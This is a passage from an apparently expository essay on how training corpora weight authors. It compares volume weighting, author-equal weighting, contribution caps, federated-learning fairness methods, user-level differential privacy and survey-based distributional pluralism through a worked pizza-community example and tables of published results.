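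### Writers or readers

Linguists faced a version of this problem when they began to build corpora by hand. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in Corpus Design*, argued that linguists should first define the population a corpus is meant to represent, because otherwise nobody can judge how well it does. The Brown corpus represented English texts printed in the United States in 1961, and the LOB corpus represented those printed in Britain that year. Their compilers divided the texts into fifteen categories, such as press reports and mystery fiction, and sampled at random within each.

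That population consisted of texts. Grieve and colleagues likewise define a variety of language as a population of texts, and add that one person's language can count as a variety. By that definition, the pizza corpus mostly represents one person's dialect, and the model's 91% is an accurate description of it. Weighting by volume is a mistake only when someone treats a sample of texts as a sample of people.

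Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992), in *Corpus Design Criteria*, distinguish two ways to define a population of texts: by the language people produce or by the language they receive. A corpus of production would include many writers with few readers each, and a lot of private conversation and correspondence. A corpus of reception would give "tremendous weight" to the few writers and speakers who reach a wide audience through the media. They thought that production defines a variety of language but that it isn't feasible to sample it representatively, so in practice a corpus builder has to consider both.

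Weighting by readership would multiply each text's tokens by its number of readers. Suppose that most members of the pizza community have muted the prolific poster, so each complaint has two readers, while each occasional post has 60. The complaints then have 182 readings and the other posts have 540, so the share for "bad" falls from 91% to 25%. Readers would in effect vote by choosing what to read, which could limit the influence of people who post a lot but whom few people want to read.

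Readership weighting would also remove a lot of text, because a writer with no readers would count for zero, the same as a member who writes nothing. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper use the term "digital desert" for content that nobody sees. About 21% of the less active Twitter users in their data had no followers, compared with 0.06% of the most active. Of the 1.35 million English Wikipedia articles that people added or edited in May 2014, 31% had no visits in June.

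Among writers who do have readers, the rule would replace one kind of inequality with another. A newspaper columnist with a million readers would count for more than a thousand bloggers with a hundred readers each, combined, if they all wrote the same amount. Developers already apply a crude form of this rule when they select pages by popularity, as OpenAI did with Reddit votes for GPT-2. Readership also doesn't measure agreement, since some people read columnists they disagree with. The Wikipedia visits in the 2014 data even included visits by bots.

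## Giving every author equal weight

A developer could give one vote to each person who wrote anything, instead of counting tokens or readers. The change to training is small. The software divides each author's part of the loss by N_a, the number of tokens that author wrote.

Every author then has a total weight of 1, whether they wrote a novel or a single comment. This author-equal weighting is one end of a range of rules. If each token carries a multiplier of N_a^(−γ), as in the experiment that nobody seems to have run, an author's total weight is

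> W_a = N_a · N_a^(−γ) = N_a^(1 − γ)

which is their token count raised to a power between 0 and 1. Power 1 is volume weighting and power 0 is author-equal weighting. At power ½, someone who wrote a hundred times as much as a neighbor has ten times the neighbor's weight.

A contribution cap, which limits how much text one author may supply, is a different compromise. With a cap of B tokens, an author's weight is N_a or B, whichever is smaller, so authors below the cap count by volume and those above it count equally. Weighting by a power of N_a sets no such maximum. At power ½, an author who wrote a million times as much as another still has a thousand times the weight.

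| Rule | Weight of the prolific poster | Weight of the nine occasional posters together | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting (power 1) | 91 | 9 | 91% |
| Cap of ten posts per author | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Power ½ | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| Author-equal weighting (power 0) | 1 | 9 | 10% |

Author-equal weighting makes authors equal over the whole corpus, but not in each conversation. Once N_a drops out of the formula for contextual weight, what remains is

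> weight of a in context c = f_a(c) / Σ_b f_b(c)

where f_a(c) is the fraction of a's text that falls in context c. People who write about only one subject gain from this. Suppose each of the nine occasional posters also wrote 99 posts about music, while the prolific poster wrote about nothing but pizza. Each of the nine now spends only 1% of their single vote on pizza, and the prolific poster spends all of theirs. The probability of "bad" is 1 / 1.09, or 92%, slightly more than under volume weighting. To prevent this, a developer would have to sort the corpus by subject and equalize authors within each one.

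Whether equal weighting makes a model worse depends on how the test weights authors. On a test made of new posts from the same community, 91% of which say "bad", the volume-weighted model has an average loss of 0.30 and the author-equal model 2.10. If the test counts each author once, the volume-weighted model's loss is 2.18 and the author-equal model's is 0.33. Developers usually test on held-out text from the same corpus, which favors the volume-weighted model because that text also weights authors by volume.

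### Federated learning

Developers of federated learning have to choose these weights explicitly, because their software trains one model on many people's devices and never pools the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages what it receives. The method aims to minimize

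> loss = Σ_k (n_k / n) · F_k

where n_k is the number of examples on device k, n is the total and F_k is the average loss on that device. The factor n_k / n is volume weighting. Replacing it with one over the number of devices would give every device an equal vote. The paper notes that some people use an app much more heavily than others, but it treats this as a technical obstacle and doesn't ask whether heavy users should count for more.

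Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagine a company with plenty of data from expensive phones and little from cheaper ones. Technical users make up 70% of the expensive phones' owners but 5% of the cheaper phones' owners. Most people own the cheaper phones, so a model fitted to the pooled data would suit the wrong population. The researchers train the model to do as well as possible under whichever mixture of the groups is worst for it, instead of choosing other fixed weights. In practice, this protects the group that the model predicts worst.

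One experiment compared the agnostic method with ordinary training on pooled text, using a small language model. The text came from two sources, about 300,000 short lines of film dialogue and 50,000 longer sentences from documents. Ordinary training gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) of 97 on documents and 62.5 on dialogue. The agnostic method improved documents to 86 but worsened dialogue to 78, and perplexity on the pooled text rose from 68 to 80.

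The method ignores how many people are on each side, so it doesn't weight authors equally. In the pizza community, it would give "bad" and "good" 50% each, since any other split increases the loss of one side. It would do the same if one side had one person and the other had a million.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed an adjustable version that raises each device's loss to a power:

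> loss = Σ_k p_k · F_k^(h + 1) / (h + 1)

Here p_k is the device's ordinary weight, and h (q in the paper) sets how much extra weight badly served devices receive. At h = 0 this is the standard method, and as h grows it approaches the agnostic method. With volume weights and h = 1, "bad" would get about 72% in the pizza community.

They compared three rules on four datasets. Each cell of the table gives the percent accuracy over all test examples, then the percent accuracy for the worst-served tenth of devices.

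| Data | Volume weighting | Equal weight per device | Extra weight for badly served devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 100 devices | 80.8 / 18.8 | 82.2 / 30.0 | 79.0 / 31.1 |
| Vehicle sensors, 23 devices | 87.3 / 43.0 | 86.8 / 45.4 | 87.7 / 69.9 |
| Tweets, 1,101 accounts | 65.1 / 15.9 | 66.6 / 21.1 | 66.5 / 23.0 |
| Shakespeare, 31 speaking roles | 51.1 / 39.7 | 50.9 / 41.0 | 52.1 / 42.1 |

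Equal weighting lowered overall accuracy by at most half a point and helped the worst-served devices in all four cases. But the Shakespeare gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The Twitter accounts also had fairly similar amounts of text, averaging 53 tweets with a standard deviation of 32, so they don't show what happens when one person wrote a thousand times as much as another. The Twitter model classified tweets as positive or negative. Only the Shakespeare model was a language model, and it predicted one character at a time.

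The same experiments show the main technical weakness of equal weighting. Li and colleagues suspect that it fits devices with little data too closely, memorizing their examples instead of learning what the examples have in common. On Shakespeare, accuracy for the worst-served tenth under equal weighting was 54% on training text and 41% on new text, a gap of 13 points, compared with about 7 under volume weighting. On the tweets, the gap was 21 points under both rules.

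Later work shows that a model can serve some contributors poorly for reasons other than volume. In *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021) divided a set of labeled pictures among 100 simulated devices. Each device had only a few of the ten categories, but all had the same number of pictures, so volume weighting and equal weighting were identical. Standard averaging still reached only 20% accuracy on the worst-served 5% of devices, against 47% on average. Their method, which removes conflicting parts of the devices' updates before averaging them, raised these figures to 32% and 50%.

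Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, do not use example counts. They warn that a participant can inflate a count by repeating data, as the prolific poster does. Their method gives a hospital more weight if its updates differ in direction from everyone else's and if a model built without those updates makes more errors on the hospital's data. This makes sense for hospitals that all want accurate scans, but among authors it would reward unusual writing, whether insightful or nonsensical.

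### Limiting one person's influence for privacy

Researchers who train models on private text have also had to limit how much one person can affect a model, because a model that depends heavily on one person's messages may reveal them. Their standard tool is differential privacy. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one unit of data, and any set S of possible models,

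> Pr[M(d) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) is in S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one unit of data can change the outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If the unit is one message, a person with 5,000 messages gets much weaker protection than a person with one. User-level differential privacy therefore treats everything one person wrote as a single unit. At ε = 1, adding or removing all of a person's writing changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from δ. This limit is the same however much the person wrote.

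McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, trained a next-word predictor in this way, by changing each round of federated averaging as follows:

1. The server picks each user at random with a fixed small probability, so the number of users varies from round to round.
2. The software trains a copy of the model on each chosen user's text and records the change, called the update.
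3. It shrinks any update larger than a fixed size down to that size, which is called clipping.
4. It averages the updates. A user's weight is their number of examples divided by a cap, up to a maximum of 1.
5. It adds random noise to the average, large enough to hide any single user.

Step 4 caps each person's contribution, and clipping further limits how much one person's text can change the model. Text that the model predicts badly tends to produce large updates, so clipping probably reduces the influence of people with unusual views as well as people with a lot of text.

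The researchers tested the method on Reddit posts with author names attached. They dropped every author with fewer than 1,600 tokens and cut the rest to exactly 1,600, which gave the remaining 763,430 people equal weight in training a language model that is small by current standards. The private model's first guess for the next word was right 17.49% of the time, compared with 17.62% for a model trained without noise or clipping, but the private model needed about 60 times as much computation. Both models used the equalized data, so the comparison shows the effect of privacy but not of equal weighting. The 1,600-token minimum also excluded many people. Someone who posted 30 tokens twice a month, for example, would have needed more than two years to reach it.

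Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on emails from the failed energy company Enron. The median sender had two emails in the training set and the busiest had 5,049. One method they tried, group privacy, keeps k emails per sender before training starts and adds enough noise to hide any group of k emails. Another, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a batch of senders at each training step, averages the effect of k emails from each sender, clips each average and adds noise. Because each sender in the batch counts once, the busiest sender's weight falls to about 1/380 of what it would be if every email counted equally.

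A higher cap gives the model more varied text, but under group privacy it also requires more noise. The table shows perplexity on other Enron emails under group privacy.

| Emails kept per sender | Strict privacy (ε = 1) | Loose privacy (ε = 8) | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

The best cap was five emails per author under strict privacy and ten under loose privacy. The noise raised perplexity more than the cap did. Without noise, lowering the cap from ten emails to two raised perplexity by 3.5 points, while adding noise at a cap of ten raised it by 9 points even under loose privacy. A developer who wants equal weights but not privacy can leave out the noise. User-wise DP-SGD usually did slightly better than group privacy, and a separate study of larger collections from the question site Stack Overflow and from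 news reached largely the same conclusion.

For group privacy, the software repeated the emails of any sender with fewer than k until it had k of them, and Chua and colleagues suspect that the repetition made the model worse. At a cap of ten, the software repeated the emails of at least half the senders about five times or more. Of the ways to choose which emails to keep, keeping each sender's longest gave the best results at every privacy level.

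*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing private synthetic data, describes the same preparatory step. The software selects as many examples as possible while ensuring that no user is linked to more than a fixed number of them. If that number is one, protecting each example also protects each user.

Developers can also set the cap from the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) covers statistics about how people use AI rather than training, but the trade-off is similar. A cap that is too low biases the totals, and one that is too high requires more noise. Its software therefore estimates a chosen percentile of what people contribute, in a way that protects their privacy, and uses the estimate as the cap. The bias is a drawback in these systems because they are meant to recover the total over all contributions, whereas someone who wants authors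 to count equally would use a cap specifically to reduce the influence of volume.

### Equal samples in corpora

Linguists limited how much each author contributed to a corpus long before anyone trained a neural network on text. The Brown corpus contains 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, so a long novel and a short pamphlet, if selected, supplied the same amount. The compilers of the British National Corpus, which dates from the 1990s and contains about 100 million words, took up to 45,000 words from any text by a single author. A 90,000-word novel therefore contributed at most half its words, while texts under the cap went in whole.

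Both designs limit texts rather than people, so an author could appear more than once. The compilers also started from a list of publications, so they knew what they were sampling and could look up who wrote it. Cutting each Reddit author's text to 1,600 tokens is much like the Brown design, except that it samples people and takes whatever they posted.

The linguists could discard most of the text they had because a million words was enough to compare how often common words and constructions occur in different kinds of writing. A large language model, by contrast, learns from trillions of tokens.

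### Obstacles that better data or methods could remove

The two simple ways to equalize authors are discarding text and repeating it, and both scale badly. Suppose a million people wrote 100 tokens each and a thousand people wrote ten million each. The thousand heavy writers supply 99% of the corpus. Capping each author at 100 tokens would make everyone equal but keep only 1% of the text. Repeating the light writers' text instead would mean training on it 100,000 times for every pass through the heavy writers' text, and the model would memorize it. Multiplying the loss by 1/N_a has the same problem, because it puts the same pressure on the model to fit those few tokens. With a weight of 1/√N_a, a light writer's token would count about 300 times as much as a heavy writer's, which is much milder but still far from treating tokens equally.

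Training in two stages might avoid most of the loss. A developer could pretrain on all the text, so that the model learns the language, and then continue on an equal sample from each author it can identify. McMahan and colleagues recommend a similar order for privacy, with public text first, and Chua and colleagues began with a model that had already learned English. The experiment with Chinese state media suggests that text seen late in training can strongly affect a model's answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a second stage would move a model's opinions towards equal weight for each author.

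Missing author names are also a difficulty, because the result can depend on how developers handle them. Suppose the prolific poster's 91 posts are anonymous. If the software treats each anonymous post as a separate author, "bad" returns to 91%. If it treats all anonymous posts as one author, "bad" gets 10%, but 91 different anonymous people would also share a single vote. Counting each website as an author has the same problem on a larger scale, because a forum with a million members would count as much as one person's blog. Software that recognizes writing styles might link some of the posts, but that would expose people who chose not to give their names.

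Even where authors are named, false accounts would defeat the rule. Differential privacy doesn't solve this by itself because it protects accounts rather than people, so someone with ten accounts can have about ten times the ε of someone with one.

Having a very large number of authors can cause problems even if every text is attributed correctly. Mohri and colleagues warn that their method may not generalize well if each participant counts as a separate group, and they suggest grouping similar participants. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) groups participants because a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples. But someone has to decide which authors are similar, and authors who wrote more can still get more weight within their group.

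### Questions that better data cannot settle

Even with complete records, a developer would have to decide who should have a vote. Newspapers, companies and governments write a large part of any corpus. Counting a newspaper as one author gives its thousand reporters together the same weight as one blogger, but counting each reporter separately lets an organization gain votes by hiring more writers. A press release may have one drafter and six people who approved it, none of whom believes every word. The millions of articles written by the program Lsjbot could count as one author's work, as their creator's, or as nobody's. A developer has to settle these questions before dividing by N_a, and the answers depend on what the vote is for. There is reason to give a press office a vote if the model should reflect published English, but little reason if it should reflect personal opinions.

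The rule also requires choosing whether to give people equal weight over the whole corpus or on each subject. It generally can't do both, because people divide their writing differently. Equal weight over the corpus gives people who concentrate on one subject more weight on that subject. Equal weight on each subject gives someone who writes about fifty subjects fifty times the total weight of someone who writes about one.

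Every rule in this family leaves out people who write nothing, because they have no text to weight. In the pizza community, author-equal weighting is further from the members' opinion than volume weighting, putting "bad" 45 points below the members' 55% rather than 36 points above. The cap of ten posts and the square root both come within four points of 55%, but only by coincidence. If all 90 silent members liked pineapple on pizza, both rules would give the same answers as before, but the true figure would be 1%.

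## Matching the views of a whole population

Volume weighting and author-equal weighting both ignore the 90 members of the pizza community who posted nothing. To include them, a developer has to start from the members instead of the posts. The developer would aim for a model that writes "bad" 55% of the time, because 55 of the 100 members think pineapple on pizza is bad.

Researchers call this aim distributional pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to a population, so that for any prompt the model should be as likely to give each response as that population is. The paper also describes two other ways of handling disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas the public accepts at a given time), presents all the reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive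 but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant share of people agree with it. Such a model would explain why some people like pineapple on pizza and others don't. A steerably pluralistic model answers as a named group or school of thought would, so it would write "good" if a user asked for the occasional posters' view.

Neither Overton nor steerable pluralism requires knowing how many people hold each view. Distributional pluralism does, which makes it a rival to volume weighting.

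### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually compare a model's answers with survey answers by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the survey's distribution over the possible answers and q is the model's, then

> JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ r) + ½ · KL(q ‖ r), where r = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the derivation of volume weighting. Comparing both distributions with their average keeps the result finite even if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

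Under volume weighting, the pizza community's q is 91% "bad" and 9% "good", while p is 55% "bad" and 45% "good". Their average, r, is 73% "bad" and 27% "good". KL(p ‖ r) is 0.107 and KL(q ‖ r) is 0.147. The divergence is the mean of these two values, 0.127.

| Source of the answers | "bad" | Divergence from the members' 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting, temperature 1 | 91% | 0.127 |
| Volume weighting, temperature 0 | 100% | 0.273 |
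| Author-equal weighting, temperature 1 | 10% | 0.179 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.002 |

The coin toss does best only because the members happen to be almost evenly divided. A good score on one question means little, so researchers average over hundreds or thousands of questions.

Many papers instead report the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, often under the same abbreviation. Percentage improvements look smaller when measured by distance, since cutting the divergence on a question by three quarters only halves the distance.

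A model can also score well overall while leaving out an answer that some people chose. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), 70%, 20% and 10% of respondents choose three answers, and a model assigns those answers probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of respondents chose.

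### Why this rule needs outside data

Anyone with the corpus and its author labels can calculate the result of volume weighting or author-equal weighting. The 55% figure also depends on the views of members of the population who wrote none of the corpus, so a developer has to decide whom to ask and then ask them.

We can't assume that people who write represent those who don't. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and received 439 responses. Of the respondents who thought their opinion was in the minority, 72.1% kept quiet about it. Respondents who thought they were in the minority were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. This silence reinforces itself because each person who keeps quiet makes the apparent majority larger.

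Sorensen and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more text from a population should make a model represent it better. But if the same people in the pizza community wrote ten times as many posts, with each person's share unchanged, the 36-point error would not change.

A random sample of 400 people estimates an evenly divided opinion to within about five points, however large the population. A bigger sample that isn't random can do much worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of Indian adults with official vaccination records. The larger was an online survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and no random sample. The smaller had a median of 2,700 and a designed sample. Estimates of how many adults had received a first dose were off by 37% on average in the larger survey, even after weighting, and by 14% in the smaller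 one.

### Reweighting to known population shares

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each group:

> weight of a respondent in group g = g's share of the population / g's share of the sample

A developer could do the same with authors. Suppose half of the pizza community is over 40, but the prolific poster is the only writer over 40. If authors start with equal weights, the prolific poster then represents 50 people and each occasional poster represents between five and six. The estimate is 50% "bad", which is close to the true 55% only by luck. If the prolific poster had liked pineapple on pizza, the estimate would have been 0%.

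The result also depends on whether the developer weights authors or text. Suppose a second member over 40 posts "good" once. If the developer weights the text of each age group, authors within a group still count in proportion to how much they post. The prolific poster wrote 91 of the group's 92 posts, so "bad" stays at about 49%. Weighting authors equally within each group lowers it to 25%.

In 2016, a tracking poll sponsored by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times drew controversy over the weight it gave one respondent, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Donald Trump. The poll had few young black men among its respondents. Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, quotes a New York Times report that the man sometimes had 30 times the weight of the average respondent, enough on his own to put Trump's support among black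 voters in double digits. The poll's director replied that leaving him out would change the national estimate by less than one percent. Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) defends the weights on the ground that young minority voters would count for too little without them.

Pollsters can trim the largest weights, which works like a contribution cap, but then the groups with few respondents are underrepresented again. Gelman recommends multilevel regression and poststratification instead. The pollster fits a model that predicts opinions from traits such as sex, age and education, so the estimate for a small group also draws on similar people outside it. The pollster then averages the predictions using each group's share of the population. This reduces the influence of any one unusual respondent. Gelman warns that the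 method fails if the sample contains too many of one side's supporters even after accounting for demographics.

This correction can work on social media. *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024) examines polls from the 2016 and 2020 elections, which were mostly created by older men and leaned heavily towards Trump. Regression and poststratification brought the error down to as little as 1% or 2%. Results for online samples in general are less encouraging. Pew Research Center cites two studies of volunteers for online surveys in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it. In Pew's own comparison of nine such samples, the least biased one also adjusted for internet use, voter registration, party and ideology. Age and sex alone don't explain why some people volunteer for surveys, and they probably don't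 explain why some people post either.

A corpus poses an additional problem because its writers haven't reported their demographics. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) recommends rebalancing language data to match an ideal distribution, but the developer must know who wrote each text. *Less is more?* (Barberá, 2016) uses machine learning to estimate any American Twitter user's age, gender, race, party, income and likelihood of voting. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) covers Europe and also estimates how likely people in each demographic group are to be on the platform. Applying these methods to a whole corpus would mean profiling every writer in it.

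Weighting cannot represent a group that wrote nothing, because the formula divides by the group's share of the sample, which is zero. A group that wrote almost nothing gets a very large weight, so the estimate of its views depends on the few members who wrote.

### Reweighting the model's answers

Researchers can also leave the corpus alone and correct the mix of people a model imitates. *Out of One, Many* (2022) calls this silicon sampling. Let B be a backstory, a short description of a person, so that

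> P(answer) = Σ_B P(answer | B) · P(B)

By default, GPT-3 generates backstories in proportions that reflect internet users. The researchers replace these proportions, P(B), with the real proportions in their target population, such as everyone eligible to vote, and prompt the model with backstories in that mix.

Silicon sampling depends on P(answer | B), the model's estimate of how people with background B answer. The model learns this estimate from a corpus in which members of each group who wrote more text count for more, so the method corrects the balance between groups but not within them.

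### Training on survey answers

Sorensen and colleagues found that the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model Gemma 7B and American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after ordinary training on human feedback. Training directly on the surveys reduces the distance.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, started with pretrained models and 3,229 multiple-choice questions that Pew had put to Americans. Each training example names a group, such as people living in the South, and gives a question and the percentage of the group that chose each answer. Training minimizes

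> loss = average over groups and questions of KL(survey answers ‖ model's answers)

Next-token prediction minimizes this same divergence, with the two distributions in the same order. The loss is essentially unchanged, but a person's influence no longer depends on how much they write.

The researchers tested the models on questions from other Pew surveys and measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which is smaller when a wrong answer is close to the right one on a scale such as "very likely" to "very unlikely". An equal split among the answers has an error of 0.178. A fresh sample of real respondents has an error of 0.031, which is about the best a model could do.

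| Model | Best result from prompting | After training on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

The gains also carried over to the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and to groups absent from the training data. For groups in the training data, training Llama 2 7B closed 47% of the gap in average error between prompting and the best possible score. For the other groups, it closed about 43%.

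More survey data would help, but with diminishing returns, because a quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B's error to 0.07, still more than twice the lowest possible error.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also reports large gains from calibrating models on survey data. In one comparison, calibration raised the score for matching survey respondents from 57.7 to 83.5 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 57.8 to 82.2 for Claude 3.

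### Simulating the population without survey answers

Nobody has survey answers for every question a user might ask. *Demographic Pluralism* (September 2026) describes a method that estimates a country's answers without them and without further training. It has five steps:

1. A language model chooses the traits that matter for the question from a fixed list of age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. Age and gender are always included.
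2. Software combines the traits into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying the traits' shares in public statistics.
3. A language model removes implausible groups. For each remaining group it writes a typical person and several different perspectives that such people might have.
4. The model under test predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective.
5. Software averages the perspectives within each group and then averages the groups.

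The main comparison was with Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method that averages the answers of several models, each trained on text from a different community. The test used 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, along with a subset on health and the environment. Across four models, the new method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4%.

The remaining errors are large. The best average distances on the full set were 0.27 to 0.29, while Sorensen and colleagues reported a distance of 0.26 between American and Japanese answers in the same collection. If both papers use the same logarithm base, the method's typical error is about as large as the difference between those two countries' answers.

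Writing several perspectives per group helped a lot. For one model, writing only one per group raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31 in countries where the researchers could also check the groups' real answers. People of the same age, sex and religion evidently disagree too much for one typical member to represent them.

Surprisingly, giving every group equal weight matched the surveys slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population (0.276 against 0.284 for Qwen3-14B). Larger groups tended to have larger errors, so population weights gave more influence to the worse estimates. This practical reason for equal weights might disappear if the estimates improved. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the effect of equal weights also depends on how someone divides the population, since splitting one group into two increases its influence, much as a second account increases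 an author's influence under author-equal weighting.

A rival method that trains on survey answers beat Demographic Pluralism on Mistral 7B, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292. It did worse on the other three models, and on one of them its distance was 0.539 against 0.270.

Volume weighting can still enter through the third step, where a language model invents the perspectives. The model learned from a corpus what a retired woman with little schooling is likely to think. If such women wrote little of that corpus, the model's answer may come largely from other people's descriptions of them. *Demographic Pluralism* acknowledges that the method may reproduce stereotypes and that the plausibility filter may remove real minorities.

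### Which populations researchers choose

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects up to October 14, 2026. They classified the 29 that stated both an aim and a real group of people to compare the model with, counting some papers more than once. Wu also led the work on Demographic Pluralism.

| Aim | A population as a whole | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
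|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Countries are the most common target for distributional pluralism, probably because international surveys report results by country. A model can match a country as a whole without matching any group within it. In the pizza community, 10% of the ten writers and 60% of the silent members think pineapple on pizza is bad. A model that wrote "bad" 55% of the time whichever group a user asked about would match the whole community but be wrong about both groups.

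### Objections

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matched to a population repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also repeats their errors. If a fifth of a country believes a false rumor, a fifth of a perfectly matched model's answers will present it as true. They suggest first ruling out unreasonable answers, as for Overton pluralism, and matching the population only among the rest. Someone then has to decide what is reasonable, and the result no longer describes the whole population. Wu and Bodhwani offer a better reply by separating learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act. A chatbot's answer can state that a fifth of people believe the rumor without presenting it as true.

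This objection applies at least as strongly to volume weighting, which gives a view more weight the more often people write it. In the Korean news comments, the most active people were also the most hateful. Developers already respond by filtering the corpus and training the model further, and they could do the same for a model matched to a population.

The choice of population is also a political decision. Suppose a proposal is supported by 90% of people in a country of 10 million and 10% of people in a country of 90 million. Counting people equally gives 18% support, and counting countries equally gives 50%. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT should match, and deliberately leave the question open.

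A developer who uses volume weighting is also choosing a population. It consists of the people whose text was crawled and kept after filtering, each weighted by how much of their text remains. Few people would propose that as a way to decide whose views count. An explicit target lets people see the choice and object to it, but it also gives governments something specific to demand. A government could insist that models match a survey of its citizens, even where people are afraid to answer honestly.

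Agreement with surveys may also not carry over to ordinary writing. Suh and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each response. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured open-ended writing more directly, using human responses to three tasks that included thinking of unusual uses for an object and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The study used software to represent each text as a point, with similar texts close together, and counted a human text as covered if any model's text lay near it.

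A second sample of human texts covered about 89% of the first. On average, equally large samples from five open models covered 21% to 40% at a temperature of 0.3, depending on the task, and 50% to 55% at a temperature of 1. The models mostly missed unusual texts, which in fan fiction more often had fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Raising the temperature also pushed more of the models' texts outside the human range, which Yang and colleagues regard as a drawback. But about a tenth of the second human sample also fell outside that range, a larger share than the models averaged even at the higher temperature.

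This study measures the range of views rather than their frequency, so Wu and Bodhwani classify it under Overton pluralism, although its title mentions distributional pluralism. It doesn't show whether training on surveys would help. Volume weighting has an advantage on this objection because the model learns from open-ended text. That advantage doesn't cover people who never write, whose views can reach a model only through surveys or other people's descriptions.

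Finally, random variation is unwelcome in some uses. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of customer support, where two people with the same problem should get the same answer. Even on matters of taste, a user who asks once gets only one draw, and if the answer is "bad", they don't learn about the 45 members who disagree. The model could state the percentages instead, but models differ in how well they do this. Pavlovic and Poesio asked GPT-3.5 to estimate how people would divide over whether texts about Brexit were offensive. Its estimates diverged from the real division by 0.14, while the division among its own repeated answers diverged by 0.04 to 0.05. Some newer chatbots are better at estimating the division than at reproducing it through repeated answers.

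The objection also applies to volume weighting, which at temperature 1 is a random ballot among tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variation, but then a model matched to the population writes "bad" every time, as a volume-weighted one does, and its answers no longer reflect the members who like pineapple on pizza.
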